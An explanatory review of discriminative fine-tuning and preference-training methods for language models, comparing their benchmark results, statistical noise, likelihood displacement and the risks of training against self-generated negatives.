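In Guo and colleagues' experiments, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) scores about one point higher than SFT on standard benchmarks, and about the same as SFT followed by preference training. It does worse than DPO and SimPO when GPT-4 judges open-ended answers. The gain over SFT is probably real but smaller than reported.

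### Mathematics

For the mathematical experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on MetaMathQA and tested it on the school problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.7% | 28.2% |
| DFT | 79.15% | 28.34% |
| DFT2 | 78.77% | 28.62% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so DFT's lead is about 19 questions. A score near 78% on this test has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, DFT leads by 7 questions and DFT2 by 21, both too few to count as an improvement. The SFT scores come from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a model from the dataset's developers, so differences in training setup could explain part of the gap.

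### General benchmarks

The second experiment trained on UltraFeedback's preferred answers and tested on seven benchmarks. All but GSM8K and IFEval are multiple-choice, and the software scores those by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without having the model write an answer.

| Benchmark | SFT | DFT | DFT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 62.18 | 61.69 | 61.66 |
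| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.04 | 52.23 | 54.14 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.59 | 83.95 | 83.20 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 78.06 | 78.37 | 77.82 |
| ARC (school science) | 63.65 | 64.25 | 64.42 |
| GSM8K | 45.26 | 48.22 | 45.49 |
| IFEval | 49.72 | 51.20 | 51.20 |
| Average | 61.79 | 62.84 | 62.56 |

GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval account for nine-tenths of DFT's gain. The IFEval difference is 8 prompts out of 541. TruthfulQA accounts for three-quarters of DFT2's gain.

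The GSM8K gain is the most convincing because it recurs on other models. When Guo and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback training with Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama3-8B-instruct, DFT beat SFT on GSM8K by 2.1 and 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 on Mistral. DFT2 showed no consistent gain, with differences from SFT of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

Over all seven benchmarks, DFT raised the average from 40.63 to 41.07 for the Qwen model and from 67.56 to 69.44 for the Llama model. The Llama result is hard to interpret because Meta had already trained that model to follow instructions, and the comparison leaves out its scores before any further training. SFT on UltraFeedback may have lowered those scores, in which case DFT may only have lowered them by less.

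### Is the gain larger than the noise?

Guo and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. The Hugging Face model card for the released checkpoint, *Mistral-7B-DFT*, lists a single seed, 42.

The next best evidence comes from twelve DFT runs on UltraFeedback, which the paper reports with different moving-average rates, numbers of negatives, sampling temperatures and instructions for generating negatives. This count excludes a run without a moving average, which did far worse. The twelve average scores range from 62.15 to 62.84, with a mean of 62.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, and all of them beat the SFT score of 61.79.

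That makes a real gain likely, but the headline run is the best of the twelve. Judging by the mean, the gain is about 0.7 points, not 1.05. Guo and colleagues mention no separate validation data, and in each of these tests they adopted the setting with the highest benchmark average. They also had up to 48 combinations of learning rate, temperature and moving-average rate to choose from for DFT, but only four learning rates for SFT.

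Even 0.7 is uncertain. There is only one SFT run on Mistral, so nobody knows how much SFT scores vary between runs. The twelve runs also share the same test questions, so their spread doesn't measure how the gain would change on a different set. For a single model, the choice of questions adds an error of about half a point to the seven-benchmark average. The error in the difference between two models should be smaller, because they tend to get the same questions right.

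The SFT baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Guo and colleagues trained the SFT stage of their preference pipeline at a learning rate of 0.000002, the highest they tried. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used a rate ten times higher for SFT on the same base model, though with larger batches. A higher rate might have helped DFT as well, so it could have either widened or narrowed the gap.

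### Preference losses with the same negatives

If DFT's loss makes good use of self-generated negatives, it should outperform preference losses trained on the same negatives. Guo and colleagues tested several such losses, including KTO, ORPO and DPO-P. KTO trains on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. ORPO adds a preference penalty to the SFT loss. DPO-P modifies DPO to penalize drops in the preferred answer's probability.

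| Training | Five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | IFEval | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From the base model** | | | | |
| SFT, no negatives | 67.5 | 45.26 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
| DFT | 68.1 | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |
| ORPO | 67.0 | 45.41 | 53.41 | 61.97 |
| SimPO plus SFT loss | 67.0 | 42.53 | 43.62 | 60.13 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 43.97 | 38.08 | 59.53 |
| SPIN | 67.1 | 46.02 | 23.11 | 57.80 |
| DPO-P | 67.1 | 40.48 | 25.32 | 57.33 |
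| SimPO | 67.7 | 2.58 | 18.85 | 51.40 |
| **From the SFT model** | | | | |
| DPO | 70.6 | 30.71 | 26.43 | 58.57 |
| SimPO | 71.4 | 2.43 | 39.37 | 56.98 |

SimPO scores slightly higher than SFT on the multiple-choice tests, and SPIN scores higher than SFT on GSM8K, so their poor results in the last column don't show a general failure. Their losses are mostly in the ability to write an answer in the required form. GSM8K is scored strictly on format here, so SimPO's 2.58% doesn't necessarily mean that the model can no longer do arithmetic.

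I don't think starting from the base model is a fair test of these losses, because most of them are meant for a model that already answers questions. Tunstall and colleagues found that DPO performed very poorly on base Mistral-7B without SFT first. *KTO* (2024) describes DPO models trained without SFT as rambling and inventing entire conversations. Models trained with KTO alone didn't have this problem, and the Llama versions with 13 and 30 billion parameters were competitive with those that had SFT first.

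The difference in losses may explain this. A logistic loss on pairs nearly stops training once the model separates the good answer from the bad one, and a base model may be able to do that without learning to write the good answer. Under SimPO, the log-probability of the good answers fell during training. DFT keeps the full SFT term at every step, so it can teach the model to answer while also lowering the probability of the negatives.

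Methods that also include an SFT term are therefore a fairer comparison. Adding one to SimPO raised its average from 51.40 to 60.13. ORPO reached 61.97, which is 0.18 above SFT, and has the best IFEval score in the table. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' statement that preference methods can't improve on SFT with this data, although the difference is well within the noise. DFT leads ORPO by 0.87 points, much less than its 11-point lead over SimPO without the SFT term.

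Guo and colleagues also ran DPO and SimPO from an SFT model, but still used negatives that the base model had written before SFT. Both methods performed worse than SFT alone. This looks like a strong answer to the complaint about fairness, except that SPIN is designed to use fresh negatives from the SFT model. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) also samples 32 or 64 answers per prompt from an SFT model. Nobody has yet compared DFT with SPIN run as designed.

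The last row of the table also shows that averages can mislead. That model has the highest TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC scores of any Mistral model in the paper, but only 2.43% on GSM8K. A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more useful, and TruthfulQA accounts for most of DFT2's advantage over SFT.

### Rated pairs and the choice of SFT data

Preference methods usually train on rated pairs, and they do much better with them. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of the usual pipeline, both ending with preference training on UltraFeedback pairs. One begins with SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and the other with SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers.

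| Preference method | After SFT on UltraChat | After SFT on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.67 | 62.98 |
| KTO | 61.01 | 63.04 |
| SimPO | 57.86 | 62.06 |

DFT scores 62.84, more than five points above DPO in the first column and 0.14 below it in the second. Both columns use the same preference data, so most of the difference between them must come from the SFT stage. SFT on UltraFeedback with no preference training scores 61.79, higher than everything in the first column. Guo and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's preferred answers are better examples than UltraChat's. The columns also differ in other ways, because the UltraChat models are checkpoints that Meng and colleagues released, and they had one pass of SFT, while Guo and colleagues used two.

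The second column is the better comparison, since every method in it learns from the same good answers. DFT, DPO and KTO are effectively tied there. DFT matches the other two without the rejected answers, but it doesn't save computation. Training took 9.2 hours for DFT and 7.3 for DFT2, compared with 7.3 for SFT plus DPO and 6.4 for SFT plus SimPO. DFT and DFT2 also needed another 1.3 hours to generate the negatives.

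Two DPO runs started from the same SFT model and used the same good answers, differing only in their negatives. DPO scored 47.54 on GSM8K with UltraFeedback's rejected answers and 30.71 with self-generated ones. On IFEval, it scored 47.69 and 26.43, respectively. DFT gets some benefit from the self-generated negatives, which do serious harm under DPO.

### Open-ended answers

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and adjusts the win rate for GPT-4's bias towards longer answers. On this benchmark, DFT and DFT2 beat SFT and the preference methods that Guo and colleagues trained on self-generated negatives. When the preference methods were trained on rated pairs instead, DFT and DFT2 did about as well as KTO but worse than DPO and SimPO.

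Guo and colleagues point to the length of DFT's answers, which averaged 1,359 characters, compared with 1,449 for KTO, 1,477 for DPO and 1,868 for SimPO. But the win rate already includes an adjustment for length. Their own charts also show that R-DPO, a variant of DPO that discourages long answers, had a higher win rate than DFT even though its answers were slightly shorter.

A more likely explanation is that rated pairs contain information that DFT's negatives lack, namely which of two reasonable answers a judge prefers. Both answers in an UltraFeedback pair are attempts at a helpful answer, whereas DFT mostly trains the model to avoid the output of a base model that was prompted to be unhelpful.

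Methods can also rank very differently on the benchmarks than in GPT-4's judgments. SimPO after SFT on UltraChat has the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but its benchmark average is five points below DFT's. Developers could therefore reasonably choose one method for a chatbot and another for a tool that handles structured tasks.

### How many negatives?

Guo and colleagues varied the number of negatives per prompt in each training step. The figures are averages over the seven benchmarks.

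| Method | 1 negative | 2 negatives | 4 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 62.33 | 62.84 | 62.47 |
| DFT2 | 62.43 | 62.56 | 62.31 |
| SimPO plus SFT loss | 60.07 | 60.13 | 59.60 |
| KTO | 60.06 | 59.53 | 59.30 |
| SPIN | 57.41 | 57.80 | 57.42 |
| SimPO | 51.27 | 51.40 | 51.54 |

The number of negatives hardly matters on this measure, and DFT and DFT2 score highest in every column. The number had a larger effect on AlpacaEval 2, where win rates rose considerably from one negative to two, then fell at four. Guo and colleagues report that four negatives worked better than two on MetaMathQA, which fits their suspicion that the models overfit the smaller UltraFeedback dataset.

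Another possible reason for DFT's decline at four negatives is that more negatives bring its sampled objective closer to SFT's, and perhaps its results too. That would fit the drop from two negatives to four but not the rise from one to two, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

DFT2's results are more informative about robustness. When it uses one negative per step and two passes, its pool contains only two answers per prompt, which leaves the adversary almost no room to shift weight toward harder negatives. It still averages 62.43, 0.13 below its best result. Most of DFT2's gain on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from having any negatives, rather than from concentrating on the hardest ones.

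### What "without preference data" means

The first version of the paper was titled "without Reward Models and Preference Data", and the published version changed "Preference Data" to "Human Preference Data". The new wording is more accurate because the UltraFeedback experiments do depend on preferences, though not on human ones.

Tunstall and colleagues built the pairs from four language models' answers to each prompt, which GPT-4 rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used the answer with the highest mean score as the preferred one and chose the rejected one at random from the other three. The good answer that DFT trains on is therefore already the one GPT-4 scored highest of four. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls training on this data distillation from more capable models, as opposed to learning from human feedback.

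The DPO and KTO models in the comparison used no human ratings of these answers either. DFT does not need to keep the losing answers, but this saves no work with UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 has to rate all four answers to find the best. It would save work with a dataset in which an expert writes one good answer per prompt.

Choosing answers by rating also passes on the rater's priorities. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the original order on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model trained on safety data matched it on only 45.2%. A language model trained only on the preferred answers can still learn to favor helpfulness over safety.

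MetaMathQA is a better test of whether DFT can do without ratings, since its worked answers weren't selected by rating. With this training data, DFT scored 1.45 points higher than SFT on GSM8K and 0.14 points higher on MATH. Guo and colleagues don't report training DFT on randomly chosen UltraFeedback answers, which would show whether it can also do without ratings on general questions.

### Replications and extensions

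Independent tests of discriminative fine-tuning are hard to find, partly because it shares the abbreviation "DFT" with dynamic fine-tuning, the token-rescaling method of *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). The "DFT" results in *PriFT* (2026) and *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) are for dynamic fine-tuning. The evidence for discriminative fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from its inventors' own experiments, with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

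Related work has moved towards tasks where a program can check the answer. DFT uses some correct answers as negatives, which checking prevents. *NFT* (2025) trains a model on its own wrong answers to mathematical problems. It substantially improves on supervised baselines and performs about as well as leading reinforcement learning methods. *DisCO*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, applies the discriminative approach to reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Tianbao Yang is the last author of both this paper and the DFT paper.

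## What are the costs of training a model against wrong answers?

Most of the costs of discriminative and preference training arise because a bad answer's log-probability can be lowered without limit, and because lowering it helps only if the answer is actually bad. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does have a limit, since a good answer's probability cannot rise above one.

### A push with no floor

The SFT loss on an answer with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $p = 1$. Training against an answer means minimising $\log p$ instead, which falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds that this objective has no target, since it lowers one answer's probability without specifying what the model should write instead.

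In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a loss that multiplies each answer's log-probability by a reward, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. They prove that the loss has no lower bound and that its gradient with respect to a wrong answer's probability $p$ grows as $1/p$. From this they infer that training will collapse.

The $1/p$ makes the danger look worse than it is, because training adjusts logits. If an answer has its own adjustable logit, the gradients on that logit have these sizes:

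| Probability $p$ | Raising a good answer with $-\log p$ | Lowering a bad answer with $\log p$ | Lowering a bad answer with $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

None of these gradients exceeds 1, so they don't explode at the logits. But the gradient on a good answer shrinks as training succeeds, while the gradient on a bad answer grows towards 1 and stays there. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, continuing to train against a bad answer can damage the others.

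The clearest measurement of this damage comes from document ranking. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to score documents for their relevance to a query. In one run, the relevant document always had a weight of 1 and the softmax weights on the irrelevant documents always summed to 1. DFT2, the variant of discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) that needs less compute, weights its answers in the same way at $\tau = 1$. This run averaged 49.47 over 40 test datasets. Adding the relevant document to the denominator, so that the weights shrink once it scores well above the others, raised the average to 56.23. A cruder rule, which stopped training on any document the model already scored well enough, reached 56.57. Either way of limiting the training therefore raised the average by about seven points, though in ranking rather than in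 writing answers.

Liu and colleagues build the brake into the penalty. For wrong answers they replace the log-probability with the probability itself:

$$L_{\text{RIFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[r\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[r\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

With $r = -0.2$ for wrong answers, the second term lies between 0 and 0.2, and its gradient shrinks as shown in the last column of the table. The experiment used eight sampled answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems and compared RIFT with SFT on the correct samples alone. Average accuracy over seven mathematical tests rose from 25.6% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 45.8% to 48.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 42.4% to 44.3% for Qwen3-1.7B.

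The negatives may not have produced these gains. A 300-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about $10^{-29}$, so the penalty as written would have almost no gradient. It can affect training only if the software applies it to each token separately or to a length-normalised probability. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.8 also made almost no difference (37.5% against 37.2%). With a negative reward of zero, RIFT becomes SFT on the correct samples, but Liu and colleagues trained that baseline at five times RIFT's learning rate. Running the SFT baseline at RIFT's learning rate would show how much the wrong answers contribute.

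The logistic loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) already gives less weight to pairs that the model separates well. Further weakening the part of the gradient that makes rejected answers less likely does not always help. Wang, Wang and colleagues separated this part from the part that makes preferred answers more likely. At each checkpoint, they measured whether a step on either part would raise the probability of the final model's answers to held-out prompts.

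On prompts like those in training, the positive part contributed most of the model's movement towards its final answers throughout. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the negative part moved it away, but later the two swapped roles. Movement towards the final answers isn't necessarily improvement, so the win rates are more informative. Removing the negative part early lowered them, even though it was then moving the model away from its final answers. Removing the positive part late also lowered them. A schedule that gradually shifts weight from the positive to the negative part beat ordinary DPO on three models, averaged over three seeds each.

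### When the good answer loses probability too

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) emphasises that the DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, not on their level. If both answers start at −100 and training moves the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the gap widens by 20 and the loss falls, but the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

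Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They distinguish benign cases, in which the lost probability goes to equally good answers, from catastrophic ones. To rule out complicated explanations, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

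A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose one number $h$ inside the network sets three logits: $2h$ for "Never", $h$ for "No" and $-h$ for "Yes", each plus a constant. Raising "No" relative to "Never" requires lowering $h$, which also lowers "No" and raises "Yes". If $h$ falls by 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
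| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 46, as DPO requires, but the model has also become far more likely to say "Yes". If each word had its own independent logit, DPO would raise the logit for "No" and lower the one for "Never" by equal amounts, making "No" more likely. Displacement therefore comes from shared representations, and it is worst when the two answers have similar representations.

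Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for whole answers. Let $a$ be the sum of the network's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$a\cdot b - \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. In UltraFeedback, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, but simpler measures of similarity did not.

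In their most worrying result, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Displacement also occurs beyond small demonstrations and the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers both lose likelihood on held-out test pairs. *ACPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text, where the preferred answer's likelihood rises briefly and then falls. Changing the penalty for diverging from the reference model can help. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes one such change that reduces displacement and stays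 competitive with DPO, although its main tests cover one model and one dataset.

However, a preferred answer's probability should sometimes fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an average DPO step raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins comparisons more often than the model implies. If an answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the model implies 75%, DPO should lower its probability, even though it is preferred in most of its pairs.

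DFT is less exposed to displacement than DPO, because it keeps the full SFT term at every step.

### Correct answers among the negatives

Some of DFT's unchecked negatives will be correct answers. A low temperature makes this problem worse because it concentrates the weight on high-scoring negatives, and a model with some ability in the subject will tend to score correct answers highly.

Suppose four sampled negatives have average log-probabilities of −0.45, −0.60, −0.70 and −0.90 per token, and the first is a correct answer in different words. The log-sum-exp loss divides its push among them like this:

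| Sampled answer | Score | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.45 | 31% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong | −0.60 | 26% | 27% | 17% |
| Wrong | −0.70 | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| Wrong | −0.90 | 19% | 10% | 1% |

At a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues chose for DFT2 on mathematics, three-quarters of the push in this example falls on the one answer that training should leave alone. Raising the temperature would protect that answer but remove most of the emphasis on hard negatives that the robust loss is meant to provide.

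How often this happens depends on the model and the task. Liu and colleagues checked their sampled answers, so their counts give some idea. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct in 66% of its samples on MATH problems and 35% on the harder NuminaMath problems, and Qwen3-1.7B was correct in 85% and 64%. The base model in the DFT experiments was weaker and was instructed to answer badly, so its share of correct answers was presumably lower. But even if only 30% of samples are correct, a set of four will contain at least one correct answer 76% of the time.

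Di, Han and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of the harm in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematical problems, then used them as the rejected answers in DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy on five mathematical tests rose from 33.28% to 34.53%. When they dropped the requirement that the rejected solutions be wrong, accuracy was 26.99%, and this drop from 33.28% was about five times as large as the earlier gain.

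This is close to a worst case because, without the requirement, the reward for writing negatives depended mainly on how good the reasoning looked, which favours correct solutions. The change also altered the negatives in other ways, and DPO doesn't concentrate its weight the way DFT2 does. Still, the result suggests that checking the negatives can matter more than refining the loss.

### Which wrong answers are worth using?

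Di and colleagues were mainly interested in the quality of the wrong answers. Methods that sample answers and reject the incorrect ones treat a formatting mistake the same as a subtle misuse of a theorem, although a trained model may already avoid the formatting mistake.

The model that writes the negatives was trained to make subtler errors by reversing the usual reinforcement learning reward. It gets a reward of 1 for a properly formatted solution with a wrong final answer, plus bonuses when a reward model and a judging model rate the reasoning highly. A correct solution gets only a small bonus, and a badly formatted one gets −1. The reward model scored the resulting wrong solutions much closer to correct ones than it scored ordinary wrong answers.

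They then applied DPO to three models that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. The paper's averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.06 | 44.41 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.73 | 32.32 | 37.36 |
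| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.03 | 27.44 | 28.31 |

Training against the plausible errors raised the three models' average scores by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. Gains this small could be noise, especially since two of the tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.9% to 36.4%. The evidence that training against ordinary wrong answers does harm is somewhat stronger, since all three averages fell, one by more than four points.

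This result is in tension with the theory of displacement, because plausible errors resemble correct solutions, and Razin and colleagues find that similar pairs are the most likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer. But these may be different kinds of similarity. A wrong solution can read as well as a correct one but use different steps, so that the model represents the two quite differently. Measuring CHES scores on these plausible errors would test this and take little compute, but nobody has done it.

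### Where likelihood training does as well or better

Independent studies of other contrastive losses are less favourable to training against negatives than Guo and colleagues' results for DFT.

In their ranking experiments, Dai and colleagues compared SFT with a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, on about 270,000 examples, each with a query, a relevant document and four irrelevant ones. SFT trained the model to answer "yes" or "no" about each document separately. InfoNCE was applied to the model's score for the word "yes". SFT scored 58.09 and the contrastive loss 56.40.

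This is not a victory for learning from good examples alone, because the SFT model also trained on the irrelevant documents, with "no" as the right answer. What differs is how the negatives enter the loss. Dai and colleagues split each gradient into a weight, which sets the size of the update, and a direction, and then trained all four combinations:

| | SFT direction | Contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|
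| **SFT weight** | 58.09 | 57.88 |
| **Contrastive weight** | 56.99 | 56.40 |

Changing the weight accounts for 1.1 to 1.5 points, and changing the direction accounts for 0.2 to 0.6. The contrastive weights depend on how documents compare with one another, so they become small once the relevant document scores higher than the others. Under SFT, an irrelevant document keeps a large weight as long as the model considers it relevant, however well the relevant document scores. Contrastive training can therefore shrink the weights too much. Few tasks allow this form of SFT, though, because it needs a question with a yes-or-no answer.

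*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests a case closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Code editors use small models to fill gaps in a program, and these models sometimes use methods or variables that don't exist. The researchers took real lines from public code in eight programming languages and had GPT-5-series models write a plausible wrong version of each, for example with an invented method name or a fictitious import. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 100,000 of these pairs in three ways. SFT used only the developers' lines, while DPO and ORPO also used the wrong versions.

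The main test has 1,950 gaps and is scored by exact match with the developer's code. For the last column, each completion is cut to the correct number of lines before scoring.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model | 7B model, extra lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

ORPO beats SFT by 0.7 points on the larger model, or about 14 gaps, and the two score within two points of each other on eight further tests. With ORPO, the model learned almost nothing from the wrong versions beyond what it learned from the right ones, while with DPO, the wrong versions made the model much worse than it was before training.

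Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to the model writing past the end of the gap. This explains part of the drop, but removing the extra lines recovers only 1.6 points and leaves DPO 23 points below the untrained model. Likelihood displacement could explain much of the rest. Each pair differs by little more than one identifier, so the two sides should have very similar representations. The tokens they share largely cancel in the DPO loss, so training does little to teach the model how to write the line or where to stop. ORPO trains on the same pairs without collapsing, presumably because its SFT term still covers every token.

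Erfanian and colleagues conclude that SFT can match contrastive training when the data consists of hard examples. Their main training set was not filtered by difficulty, so the evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which a panel of three language models judged each wrong version without being told it was wrong. SFT on 5,000 lines written by developers scored 32.7% on the main test when the wrong versions fooled few judges, compared with 37.4% for the middle group and 37.7% for the hardest. Negatives can therefore help select training examples without entering the loss. The benefit seems to shrink with more data, since the groups scored within one point of each other at about 16,600 lines. All three small runs also scored below the untrained model's 42.9%.

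### Does either objective preserve valid alternatives?

A prompt often has several good answers, and SFT on one of them takes probability from the others. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, measured how often SFT nearly eliminates an alternative by counting how many tokens with a probability of at least 5% in the original model fell below 0.1% after training. Between 3.7% and 13.3% of these tokens did so after ordinary SFT on UltraFeedback, depending on the model.

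The proposed remedy, LP-SFT, keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty on the other likely tokens at each position. It takes the original model's ten most likely tokens, removes the right one, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The penalty is the KL divergence between these proportions before and during training. The right token's probability can still rise freely, but the alternatives must shrink roughly in proportion to one another. With this penalty, training eliminated 0.8% to 1.8% of the alternatives.

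If lost alternatives were the main damage from SFT, it should show most when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Wang, Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions, then tested it on 500 MATH problems:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| SFT | 51.6% | 85.8% |
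| LP-SFT | 64.2% | 89.2% |

SFT lowered the score by 18 points on a single attempt and by under 4 points on 16, so the model could still produce most of the correct solutions but was less likely to. LP-SFT recovered most of both losses, and it seems to protect against forgetting in general as well as preserve variety. However, its benefit depends on the original model's alternatives being worth keeping. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, SFT on UltraFeedback did slightly better than LP-SFT on both measures.

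It is less clear whether training against negatives preserves more diversity. Lowering one answer with a log-probability penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes the result as squeezing, in which probability collects on outputs the model already favours. But if the negative is the dominant answer, lowering it can spread probability more evenly. DFT's exact objective adds an incentive to spread probability only when $\tau$ is below 1.

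Liu and colleagues argue that contrasting right and wrong solutions makes a model explore more strategies. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, DPO averaged 40.7% on single attempts and SFT on the model's own correct answers averaged 45.8%, but both solved 66.1% of problems within eight attempts. DPO's larger gain from extra attempts could reflect more varied strategies or less consistent answers. The gain was larger for DPO in only four of six such comparisons, and often by less than a point.

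No study has compared DFT or DPO with LP-SFT on how well they preserve valid alternatives. LP-SFT has the best direct evidence, because it protects these alternatives explicitly. Training against unchecked samples risks suppressing them, since the model is trained against any valid alternative among the samples.

| Issue | Maximum-likelihood training | Training against negatives | Ways to limit the cost |
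|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | The push fades as the good answer's probability nears one | The push on a bad answer's log-probability never fades by itself | A logistic loss, or the right answer in the denominator |
| Probability of the good answer | Training raises it directly | It can fall while the gap widens | Remove very similar pairs, keep an SFT term |
| Correct answers among the negatives | No sampled negatives | A low temperature puts most weight on them | Check the answers, raise the temperature |
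| Quality of the data | Needs good answers | Also needs informative wrong answers, and poor ones can do harm | Use plausible errors known to be wrong |
| Valid alternatives | Some almost disappear | Unclear overall, but sampled alternatives become targets | Preserve the proportions among likely tokens |

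## Can preference training withstand a change in users or prompts?

Developers collect preference pairs from particular labellers who judge answers to particular prompts, but the finished model serves people who may want other things or ask other questions. Robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) train for the worst case among such changes, and they usually beat plain DPO in their inventors' tests. But they often beat it by as much when users and prompts haven't changed, so part of their advantage probably comes from correcting weaknesses in the DPO runs.

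### A change in taste and a change in questions

A preference pair records a prompt $x$, two answers and a choice $s$ between them. Its probability has three factors:

$$P(x)\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;P(s\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

A prompt shift changes the first factor, as when a model trained mostly on everyday questions starts to receive legal ones. A preference shift changes the last factor, because new users choose differently between the same answers to the same prompt.

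Guarding against a prompt shift means letting the adversary reweight the prompts and minimising the DPO loss on the worst permitted mixture. Guarding against a preference shift means letting it reverse choices. Let $m$ be the margin of a pair, which is $\beta$ times the difference between its two log-probability ratios, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. If a share $\epsilon$ of users would choose the other answer, the expected loss becomes

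$$(1-\epsilon)\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big)+\epsilon\big(-\log\sigma(-m)\big)=-\log\sigma(m)+\epsilon m.$$

The protection therefore comes from a penalty on the margin. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, whereas the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Jian and Yang include a penalty of this kind in their three-level method.

KLDPO and WDPO, the two methods of Xu and colleagues, each put one ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and choices. KLDPO uses a KL set, which only allows existing pairs to be reweighted, so it can represent the tastes of new users only if some training pairs already express them. If the labellers chose the shorter answer in every pair, no reweighting would produce a population that prefers longer answers.

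### KLDPO: exponential weights on badly ranked pairs

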